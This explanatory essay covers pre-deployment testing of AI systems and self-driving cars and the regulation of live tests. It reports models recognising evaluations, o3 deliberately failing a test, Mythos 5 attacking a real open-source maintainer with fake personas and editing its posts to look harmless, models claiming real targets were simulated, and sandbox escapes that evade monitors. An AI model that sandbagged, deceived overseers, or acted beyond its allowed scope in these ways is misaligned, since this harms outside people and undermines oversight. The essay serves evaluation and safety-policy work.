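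*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares results from a simulator with results from a test track. The researchers simulated a self-driving car meeting a pedestrian who crosses the road, then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. About 63% of the cases that were unsafe in the simulator were also unsafe on the track, and about 93% of the safe ones were also safe. The simulator was therefore useful for finding unsafe cases, but a safe result in it didn't guarantee a safe result on the track. The researchers ran few cases and didn't choose them at random, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic.

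A car doesn't normally perform better because it is being tested, but Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and clean up their exhaust during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming it to.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests of language models contain many clues that they are tests, such as made-up companies and networks with no ordinary users. The sandbox can also reveal who is running the test. In April 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity.

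Newer models often voice suspicions that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. A tester who runs it 1,000 times without seeing misbehavior would normally use the 3/n rule to rule out a rate above 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, the other 40 are the informative ones, and they rule out only rates above 7.5%. Even 7.5% may be too low a limit, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

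Evaluation awareness does no harm if the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, a property called evaluation invariance. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic has published far more about how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test than about how that suspicion affects its behavior. When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, they found signs in 43% of the transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. But a developer also needs to know how the behavior changes, because a model that thinks it is in a test could become more careful, or more reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

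Some models have changed their behavior to affect what happens to them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score. A dangerous-capability test would be worthless if a model did this consistently, because its low score would wrongly suggest that it lacked the capability.

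Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings for this reason. A tester with that access can try to suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test and see whether its behavior gets worse. This is a better experiment than asking the model whether it noticed the test, but it works only if the tester has found the right signs.

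### The institute's own incident

In July 2026, models in one of UK AISI's own tests took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. A model took such action in ten of the runs. The investigators counted 19 actions in total, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

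The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, whereas in Anthropic's incidents someone had left a connection open by mistake. The institute had also switched off the filters against cyberattacks. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

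The activity began on July 25 but went undetected until July 28 because nothing was monitoring the test itself. That day, a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

Willison, a blogger who writes about AI, found it unsurprising that models with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. That seems fair, especially since UK AISI had already had a warning. On July 21, it published an account of an earlier test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. In that test, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The fake identities were harder to predict, since the institute had never seen a model target real people in this way.

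Some of the July runs also had faulty instructions, which led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

A short rehearsal might have caught the problem. Anthropic counted unauthorized actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. If the model had behaved the same way in a sealed copy of the challenge with a fake GitHub, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing at least one unauthorized action. The true chance may have been lower because the runs weren't independent: some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. It also depends on whether the model would have treated the fake GitHub like the real one.

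### Telling the model that its target is real

In October, UK AISI published a replay of the attack in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During the original run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The researchers wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real people.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. During a long task, software regularly condenses the model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can keep going. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, indicating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue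 for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer.

More information corrected Mythos 5's answers without changing what it did. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. By the 3/n rule, its true attack rate under these conditions was probably at least 88%.

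A direct order worked better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, which is still far too high for an unambiguous instruction.

Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would cause real harm, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Claude, showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

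The institute also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
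| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but shouldn't get the same credit. GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because it couldn't find a workable way to do so, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might attack. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Claude models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

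GPT-6 Astra's result is also difficult to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may be more careful on the real internet, but its instructions didn't permit the attacks in the simulation either.

### Anthropic's reruns

Anthropic used a similar method in its September assessment of the break-ins that models carried out from its partner's misconfigured environments. In July, it had accepted that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It based that explanation mainly on what the models had written in their reasoning. To test the explanation, the researchers cut the transcripts at chosen points, changed some of the evidence, and let the models continue.

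| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | Acknowledges this more often, but acts about as before |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host is on the public internet | Never uploads the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits just before it acts | Stops in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stops in 40% |
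| Internal research model | None | Backs off within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning starts with a statement that the target is real | Backs off in 100% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning starts with a statement that the internet is simulated | Backs off in 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody authorized the attack | Attacks much less often |

Anthropic changed its mind because of the Mythos 5 results. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. When the model was given stronger evidence that the target was real, just before it committed to uploading its malicious package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, the same share as before.

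The model could also judge the evidence correctly outside the task. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool response separately, the copies labeled 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its actions. It seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The original explanation fits the internal research model better, since its behavior did depend on whether it thought the target was real. But the reruns suggest that it stopped in the original run partly by luck. When the researchers offered it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

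Mythos 5 stopped its original attack after one clear line in Anthropic's reruns but continued despite 16 clarifications in the institute's reruns. The timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest response, before the model had committed to its plan, while the institute put its clarifications in a summary of work already well advanced. The effect of Anthropic's reminder also faded, which suggests that a warning works best immediately before the action. Even in Anthropic's version, the model still pursued the plan in 22% of reruns by looking for a simulated way to upload the package.

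Anthropic also built full simulations of the incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in roughly 30%. In the institute's challenges, the two newer models' rates were 1% and 0.3%. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but the other two models' rates were roughly 30 and 100 times higher in Anthropic's simulations than in the institute's challenges. The two organizations used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither rate is wrong. But a developer can't use the rate from one laboratory test to forecast how often a behavior will occur live.

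### What a model's own account is worth

The reruns suggest that asking a model what it believes can help developers find problems, but that its answers are too unreliable to prove there are none.

A system's answers about its own conduct change with the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Such answers also don't predict behavior well. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases but then carried on with the task in 210 of those 225, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

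A model can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such statements in the company's internal use, or about one session in 130 if OpenAI counts by session. Mythos 5 described what it found as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions during the package attack. The models and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that a model is most likely to make this claim when it would excuse its behavior. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss bad behavior in a test because the model wrote that nothing was real.

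Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's explanation led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behavior.

Some reasoning may never appear in writing. Researchers measured this with mathematics problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the institute's December findings. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening,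 some faster than expected.

### Replaying real work before release

A developer can make a test more realistic by building it from real work. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, published in June 2026, describes OpenAI's version, called deployment simulation. OpenAI gives a new model recorded tasks that people gave to an earlier model, then estimates how often the new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI applies the same idea inside the company when it replays Codex work.

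This is close to a silent trial for language models. The requests come from real users, with their vague instructions and half-finished files, so they contain fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario does. OpenAI can also check its forecast after release. If it predicts from the replays that a model will delete files without permission in one task in 2,000, it can look for that rate among the first million tasks. A forecast that is off by a factor of two may still be good enough to decide which problem to fix first.

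The method is weak on rare events and new kinds of use, which are what a prerequisite for live testing most needs to cover. Running 100,000 replays without a failure only rules out failure rates above about one in 33,000, and a popular model may handle many times 100,000 tasks in a day. The recordings also reflect what people asked of the old model, so they don't include the week-long jobs that people will give its successor. OpenAI's long-horizon model caused problems because it kept working where earlier models had given up.

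Tool use is another problem for replays, because a recorded conversation contains only the responses to the old model's commands. If the new model runs a different command, testers have to simulate the response, and a careful model may notice that it is simulated. If the replay starts halfway through a task, the new model also starts from the old model's earlier decisions, good or bad. Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in its reruns, where some of the misbehavior may continue what was already in the transcript.

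### Should cyber tests run on the internet?

Models are more likely to detect a test if its websites are fake, but using real websites involves people who never agreed to take part. Security companies have traditionally kept their sandboxes offline to avoid involving those people, and the incidents of 2026 have started a debate about whether that still works for AI.

In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues that testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what a model can do. He and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav knows the subject well, but his company also ran the misconfigured environments from which several models reached the internet. Federico Charosky, founder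 of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late to go back because companies are already testing models on the internet, whether they mean to or not.

Anthropic and the UK institute now put more weight on isolation. Anthropic normally requires its outside testers to work offline. The institute used to allow internet access in this kind of test but now requires a reason for each case. It also says the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, doesn't take a side in the article but warns that there may be victims nobody knows about. That warning counts against allowing open internet access, since some of Claude's break-ins also went unnoticed.

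Charosky's argument is the weakest, because something already happening doesn't justify doing more of it. Lahav is right that an offline test can underestimate a model, but testers can reduce that problem with a filtered internet connection. The filter would permit approved downloads and block posting, registering accounts and contacting strangers. It has to be strict, since even a request to download a file can carry data out. With this filter, Mythos 5 could have fetched its tools but could not have pressured the maintainer.

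Testers can't learn from a filtered connection whether a model would attack a stranger if it could. To find out, they need a convincing fake stranger, and the best models may recognize the fake. This is a real limitation of laboratory testing, but testing on actual strangers would harm them whenever a model failed to hold back.

### What can rest on observed behavior

A developer can rely on observed behavior when the system cannot tell a test from live use, or has no tendency to act on the difference. For example, the developer can rely on tests of a robot's brakes, which cannot detect that they are being tested, and on a silent trial of a sepsis program, provided that the patients resemble those it will later be used on. In these cases, the developer mainly has to make the test conditions representative and run enough trials.

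For language models, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. A model that breaks out of a sandbox has shown that it can, but one that stays inside may be unable to get out, may not have tried, or may have guessed that someone was watching. Observed behavior can therefore justify stronger precautions or stopping a release, but it can't by itself establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability or won't harm strangers when it can.

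Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, helps less than one might hope. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) classes it as a form of testing, because researchers still draw conclusions mostly from observed examples, and contrasts it with methods such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will respect the limits of a task. Anthropic's interpretability results on Mythos 5 only weakly suggested that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

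Developers can sort the prerequisites by whether a technician could check them with the model switched off. A technician could check the network connection, the passwords stored in the sandbox, the permissions on each account, and a stop function that cuts power or output at the server. None of these checks depends on the model being honest or making an effort. Developers should replace any prerequisite that can't be checked this way with one that can. For example, "the model won't contact real people" could become "the model has no route to real people".

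A developer has to test a monitor with a model running, but can use a model that is trying to get past it. In the institute's December tests, a monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A developer should still plan around the 45%, because the refusals depend on the model's cooperation. 凤凰网科技 also reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. A stronger sandbox therefore blocks the easy escapes and leaves those a monitor is most likely to notice.

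## Who decides that the checks are sufficient, and can they be too strict?

Regulators decide in some cases, and developers in others, whether a system has passed enough checks for its first live test. California's motor-vehicle department grants or refuses permits to test self-driving cars. A US drug trial may begin if the drug regulator doesn't object within 30 days. In some places a developer only has to declare that its system is ready. Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors to assess safeguards, but not to approve tests.

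| Method | Example | Who examines the evidence | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Self-driving cars in California | The authority | The test can't start |
| Approval by silence | New drugs in the US | The authority, within a time limit | The test may start |
| Self-certification | Driverless cars in Arizona | The developer | The test may start |
| Outside audit | Six US AI companies | An auditor the developer hires | The test may start |

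An understaffed permit office holds up safe systems along with dangerous ones. Under the other three methods, an understaffed office lets both through.

### Thirty days to stop a drug trial

Before a drug's first human trial in the United States, the developer sends the FDA an "investigational new drug" application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.40* (2011), the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, or sooner if the FDA permits it. According to *Can a protocol get IRB approval*, from WCG, a company that reviews the ethics of trials, the developer usually gets no formal clearance letter and takes the FDA's silence to mean the trial may proceed.

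A clinical hold is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the grounds for holding a phase 1 trial include:

- The volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The doctors running the trial aren't qualified for it.
- The brochure that informs those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
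- The application doesn't contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.

The FDA can put a trial on hold because information is missing, without showing that the drug is dangerous. The FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, an archived handbook page, describes a hold as the response when reviewers do not believe, "or cannot confirm", that a trial is free of unreasonable risk. So if reviewers do their job, a developer benefits from the FDA's silence only when its application is complete enough to judge.

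The FDA can also correct a mistake after the 30 days by putting a running trial on hold. *IND application procedures clinical hold* explains that no new volunteers may then receive the drug, and current patients normally have to stop taking it. When the FDA was writing these rules in the 1980s, one commenter wanted holds to wait until the developer had exhausted its appeals, except where people's safety or rights were at stake. The agency replied in *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* that the procedure has to suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. That seems right, since a quick review is acceptable only if reviewers can stop the test as soon as they find an error.

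Some trials can't start just because the FDA hasn't objected. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 21* requires researchers to get written authorization from the FDA before testing an emergency treatment on patients who can't consent, for example because they are unconscious. An ethics committee also has to approve a drug trial.

Requiring explicit approval isn't necessarily safer than letting a trial proceed if the regulator doesn't object. The British regulator approved the TGN1412 trial, including the ten-minute gaps between volunteers. Whether the reviewer asks the right question matters more. A reviewer with 30 days and a fixed list of required studies may do better than one with six months and a vague standard.

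AI models now have a 30-day review too, but the government cannot use it to order a hold. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the US government early access to their models. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for the review. A company breaks no rule if it ignores the government's objections or never submits its model, because the review is voluntary.

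### Companies that declare themselves ready

Arizona requires no trial permit for a self-driving car with a licensed driver aboard. Before running a car without a driver, a company must send the state a plan for dealing with police, along with a written statement that the car meets federal law, can obey traffic law, reaches a minimal risk condition if its system fails, and is registered and insured. The state does not have to examine any test results first.

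Texas was similarly permissive until it changed its law in 2025. A company now needs authorization from the state's motor-vehicle department to carry passengers or goods commercially without a driver, but not to test with a human driver. It gets the authorization mainly by making declarations much like Arizona's and supplying a plan for the emergency services. The department can suspend the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

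Britain requires no trial permit either, as long as a driver or remote operator is ready to take control and the vehicle is roadworthy and insured. The government's code of practice recommends that companies write a safety case and publish a shortened version, but the code isn't law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can issue permits for passenger services without a driver.

A signed declaration has some value because a company that knowingly signs a false one is easy to hold liable in court, and a manager who has to sign may ask an engineer for the evidence. Self-certification works fairly well for facts that the company certainly knows, such as whether it has insurance.

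A company's own declaration is a poor safeguard when the company is sincerely wrong. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular both mistakenly believed that the test machines were offline, so both could have declared so in good faith. Cruise could honestly have declared that its cars pulled over after a collision, but one of them dragged a woman along the street while doing so.

A state could improve these declarations with little effort by asking for the test behind each one. An official has nothing to question in the statement "The car can reach a minimal risk condition," but could at least ask about rain if the statement were "The car stopped safely in 299 of 299 trials, on dry asphalt, in daylight."

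### Auditors at six AI companies

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers.

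The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
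| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent board members check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls cover the problem behind the summer's incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House as wanting models not to access systems "in unexpected ways". This wording is useful because it draws attention to tests and training as well as customer products.

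But the auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist, and the companies set those standards themselves. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline, finish training a new model in February and give its staff access before an auditor has checked anything. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

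The accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, because the accord has no rules on qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it is assessing, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. The accord does leave this gap, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

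The scope of the audits matters most for live testing. An auditor who only read the contracts at Anthropic or OpenAI might have concluded that their partner's machines were offline, but testing the connection would have revealed the error. If the six companies want the audits to prevent another such incident, they should let auditors try the controls themselves, including those at outside partners, and give them the power to delay a test. The power to delay is harder for a company to accept, but without it an auditor may only be able to document a danger while the test goes ahead.

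### What Article 60 requires before a live test

The EU has binding rules for live tests of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Under the amended Article 60, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must write a real-world testing plan and submit it to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. The plan must cover the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring.

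If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the test and the plan as approved, provided national law recognizes approval by silence. The American drug rule is similar, but the FDA has decades of practice with detailed toxicity studies. An authority that receives its first plan for a hiring program has much less to compare it with, so its silence is weaker evidence that anyone has examined the plan properly.

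The test may last only as long as its aims require, and at most six months. The developer can extend it for another six months by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why. Developers must also register most tests in an EU database, though tests in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see.

Participants must give informed consent before taking part. The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires the developer to explain the test's purpose, conditions, expected duration and possible inconvenience, and the right to refuse or leave without giving a reason. The developer must also tell participants how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. Participants receive a copy of their dated consent.

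These rules protect "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. Someone affected by a test without taking part in it may not count as a subject. For example, if a program moves a consenting patient up the queue, another patient who never heard of the program waits longer.

Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people concerned, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. Read literally, this comes close to requiring a silent trial, since officers could hardly stop or question someone because of the software's output without affecting that person. Researchers also have to finish checking the software's mistakes before they delete the data.

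The developer and any organization using the system in the test must have it overseen by qualified people with the "necessary capacity, training and authority". An overseer who sees a problem but can't stop the test doesn't meet this requirement. Authority matters because noticing a problem may not be enough to keep a test from going ahead. OpenAI's evaluations resumed in July 2026 even though one of its teams had noticed the forbidden internet access in May.

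During the test, the authority can inspect it without warning. The developer must report serious incidents and either fix the problem immediately or suspend or end the test. The developer is also liable for damage under ordinary liability law.

### Reversible, but not necessarily accurate

The last condition in Article 60 is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". The article sets no minimum accuracy score and doesn't require the developer to run a silent trial first. The law therefore treats reversibility as a prerequisite and accuracy as something to tune in the field, the same distinction used for street robots.

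One purpose of such a test is to find out whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. If the developer had to prove accuracy in real use first, it would no longer need the test.

But a reversible decision may still do permanent harm. Suppose a triage program sends a woman with a heart attack to the back of the queue. A nurse can move her to the front as soon as someone notices the error, but the forty minutes she has already waited may have permanently damaged her heart.

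Reversal also requires someone to notice the error. Suppose a hiring program assesses 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are well suited to the job, and wrongly rejects 30 of those. If a recruiter rereads a random tenth of the rejections, they will see about three of the 30. The other 27 or so rejections could be reversed, but nobody will know they were wrong. In the mammography experiment, too, radiologists were free to disregard the wrong suggestions, but some accepted them.

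The ultrasound software in Toronto, which did no better than chance in its silent trial, could in principle have met every condition in Article 60. Other rules might still have stopped it, because the article leaves ethical review and medical device law in place. An authority could also refuse a plan that contains no evidence of accuracy. The EU could rely less on busy officials to do this by requiring a minimum result from a silent trial wherever one is possible. Developers could meet that requirement before live testing, because a silent trial measures accuracy without affecting anyone.

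### Cars, aircraft and the tests nobody covers

Article 60 doesn't cover AI in cars, aircraft and several other kinds of transport, which have their own EU safety laws. The 2026 amendment added the EU AI Act's *Art. 60a*, under which a member state may allow real-world tests of such products if it first adopts a framework for them and notifies the European Commission. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the extended testing rules apply from August 2, 2026.

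Article 60a copies most of Article 60's conditions, including the time limit, consent, qualified oversight, incident reporting and liability. But the developer and the authority must agree on the plan, so silence doesn't count as approval, as it can under Article 60. Article 60a also omits the condition that outputs can be reversed and disregarded.

Dropping approval by silence makes the rule stricter, which suits products that can kill. Article 60a probably drops reversibility because nobody can reverse a car's decision not to brake after the car has hit someone. But it doesn't require any specific ability in its place. It requires a "high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, which each country has to turn into actual tests. Instead of repeating that phrase, a framework could fill the gap by demanding proof of a working stop function and an attentive safety driver.

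Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. They don't cover ordinary chatbots or programming assistants, or the hacking tests of 2026, even though models in those tests broke into real companies. The Act doesn't regulate AI built solely for military use at all. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents, but they don't need approval under it before a first live test.

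The developer also has some influence over whether its system counts as high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that AI in a product performs a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify. This keeps trivial features out of the rules, but the boundary can be unclear. For example, Uber delayed its car's emergency braking to reduce needless stops, which improved the ride but also made a fatal crash more likely.

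### How many lives does waiting cost?

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the best-known argument against strict approval standards. It compares a policy that allows self-driving cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves compared these policies in 500 possible futures, varying factors such as how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve.

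The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, because people waiting for nearly perfect cars keep driving themselves and dying at the old rate. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over the first 15 years and exceed half a million over the longer term.

A simplified calculation shows where totals like these come from. The United States had about 37,000 road deaths a year at the time. If self-driving cars took over a fifth of the driving, and deaths were spread evenly across all miles driven, those cars' share would be 7,400 deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 740 of those deaths a year, while cars that are 75% safer would prevent 5,550. Most of the benefit comes from the later, safer cars, so early release saves very large numbers of lives mainly if it also speeds up their improvement through experience on the road and wider adoption.

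The report concerns deployment to the public, though, not the first live test. A car that is 10% safer than a human would prevent about 0.00005 deaths over California's 50,000 test miles, so saving one life would take some 18,000 such tests. During a first test, the developer also doesn't know whether the car is safer than a human. Proving a 10% advantage would take roughly four times the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% advantage.

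A supporter of faster testing could answer that every delay to the first test also delays the launch. If the eventual cars prevent 5,550 deaths a year, each week of delay means 107 more deaths, while the Tempe crash killed one person. This is a serious argument, and it can't be rebutted by pointing out that one death is terrible.

Crashes can delay a launch, just as extra checks can. Uber stopped its road tests the day after the Tempe crash and didn't resume them for 276 days. A week of extra closed-course tests is therefore worth the time if it lowers the chance of such a stoppage by more than 7/276, or about 2.5 percentage points. A few runs with a dummy and a bicycle would very likely have done that. The threshold doesn't depend on how many lives the cars will eventually save, because that number affects both delays equally. The extra week delays the launch only if engineers can't do other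 necessary work in the meantime.

Kalra and Groves argue persuasively that a regulator should not demand near-perfection before allowing a useful product on the market. Their argument also supports keeping a fleet with a known defect in service if it still hurts fewer people than human drivers do and the company limits the defect's effects while fixing it, but it does not justify skipping a ten-hour brake test.

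Some of the burden on developers has little to do with safety. According to the EU's amending regulation, late technical standards and slow national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Waiting six months for an office to open gives a developer no evidence about its system. Desai also warns that smaller developers won't be able to take part if assessments are too expensive. An extra month of paperwork that a large company can absorb might put a startup out of business, so a regulator should prefer short tests with clear pass marks to long documents.

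### Learning through gradual exposure

AI laboratories make a different argument for going live early. OpenAI argued in 2023 that laboratory work has limits because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It therefore favored releasing models gradually and improving them as it learned. It also argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt, which they wouldn't have if a much stronger model appeared suddenly.

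Good evidence supports the first part. OpenAI's own tests missed both GPT-4o's flattery and the long-running model's attempts to escape its sandbox.

Small stages can also reveal fairly rare problems. Suppose a model deletes the wrong file in one session out of 10,000. If 100 employees each run ten sessions a day, the company has a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once within 30 days. With a million users at the same rate, it would happen 1,000 times a day. A month of internal use is an easy way to avoid that, and the company can restore most deleted files from backups.

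The argument assumes that early failures are small and that someone can undo them. That is true of a chatbot's irritating tone, but not of published model weights, which nobody can recall. It also isn't true of an agent with strong hacking skills and an open internet connection, even if it has only one user, as Mythos 5's malicious package showed. A developer that wants to start small with such an agent has to limit what it can reach, since limiting the number of users does little.

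To learn from its failures, the company also has to notice them. Anthropic kept testing and releasing models for months after its earliest known break-in without learning from it, because nobody there had noticed it. A developer can therefore learn less from many unmonitored tests than from one short test whose transcripts someone reads the same day.

Gradual exposure is a good way to set a monitor's sensitivity or learn what customers want from an assistant. It can also reveal an unexpected weakness in a safeguard, as long as another safeguard contains any resulting harm. But it is a poor way to find out whether the sandbox is connected to the internet, because the first failure may affect the computer of someone outside the test.
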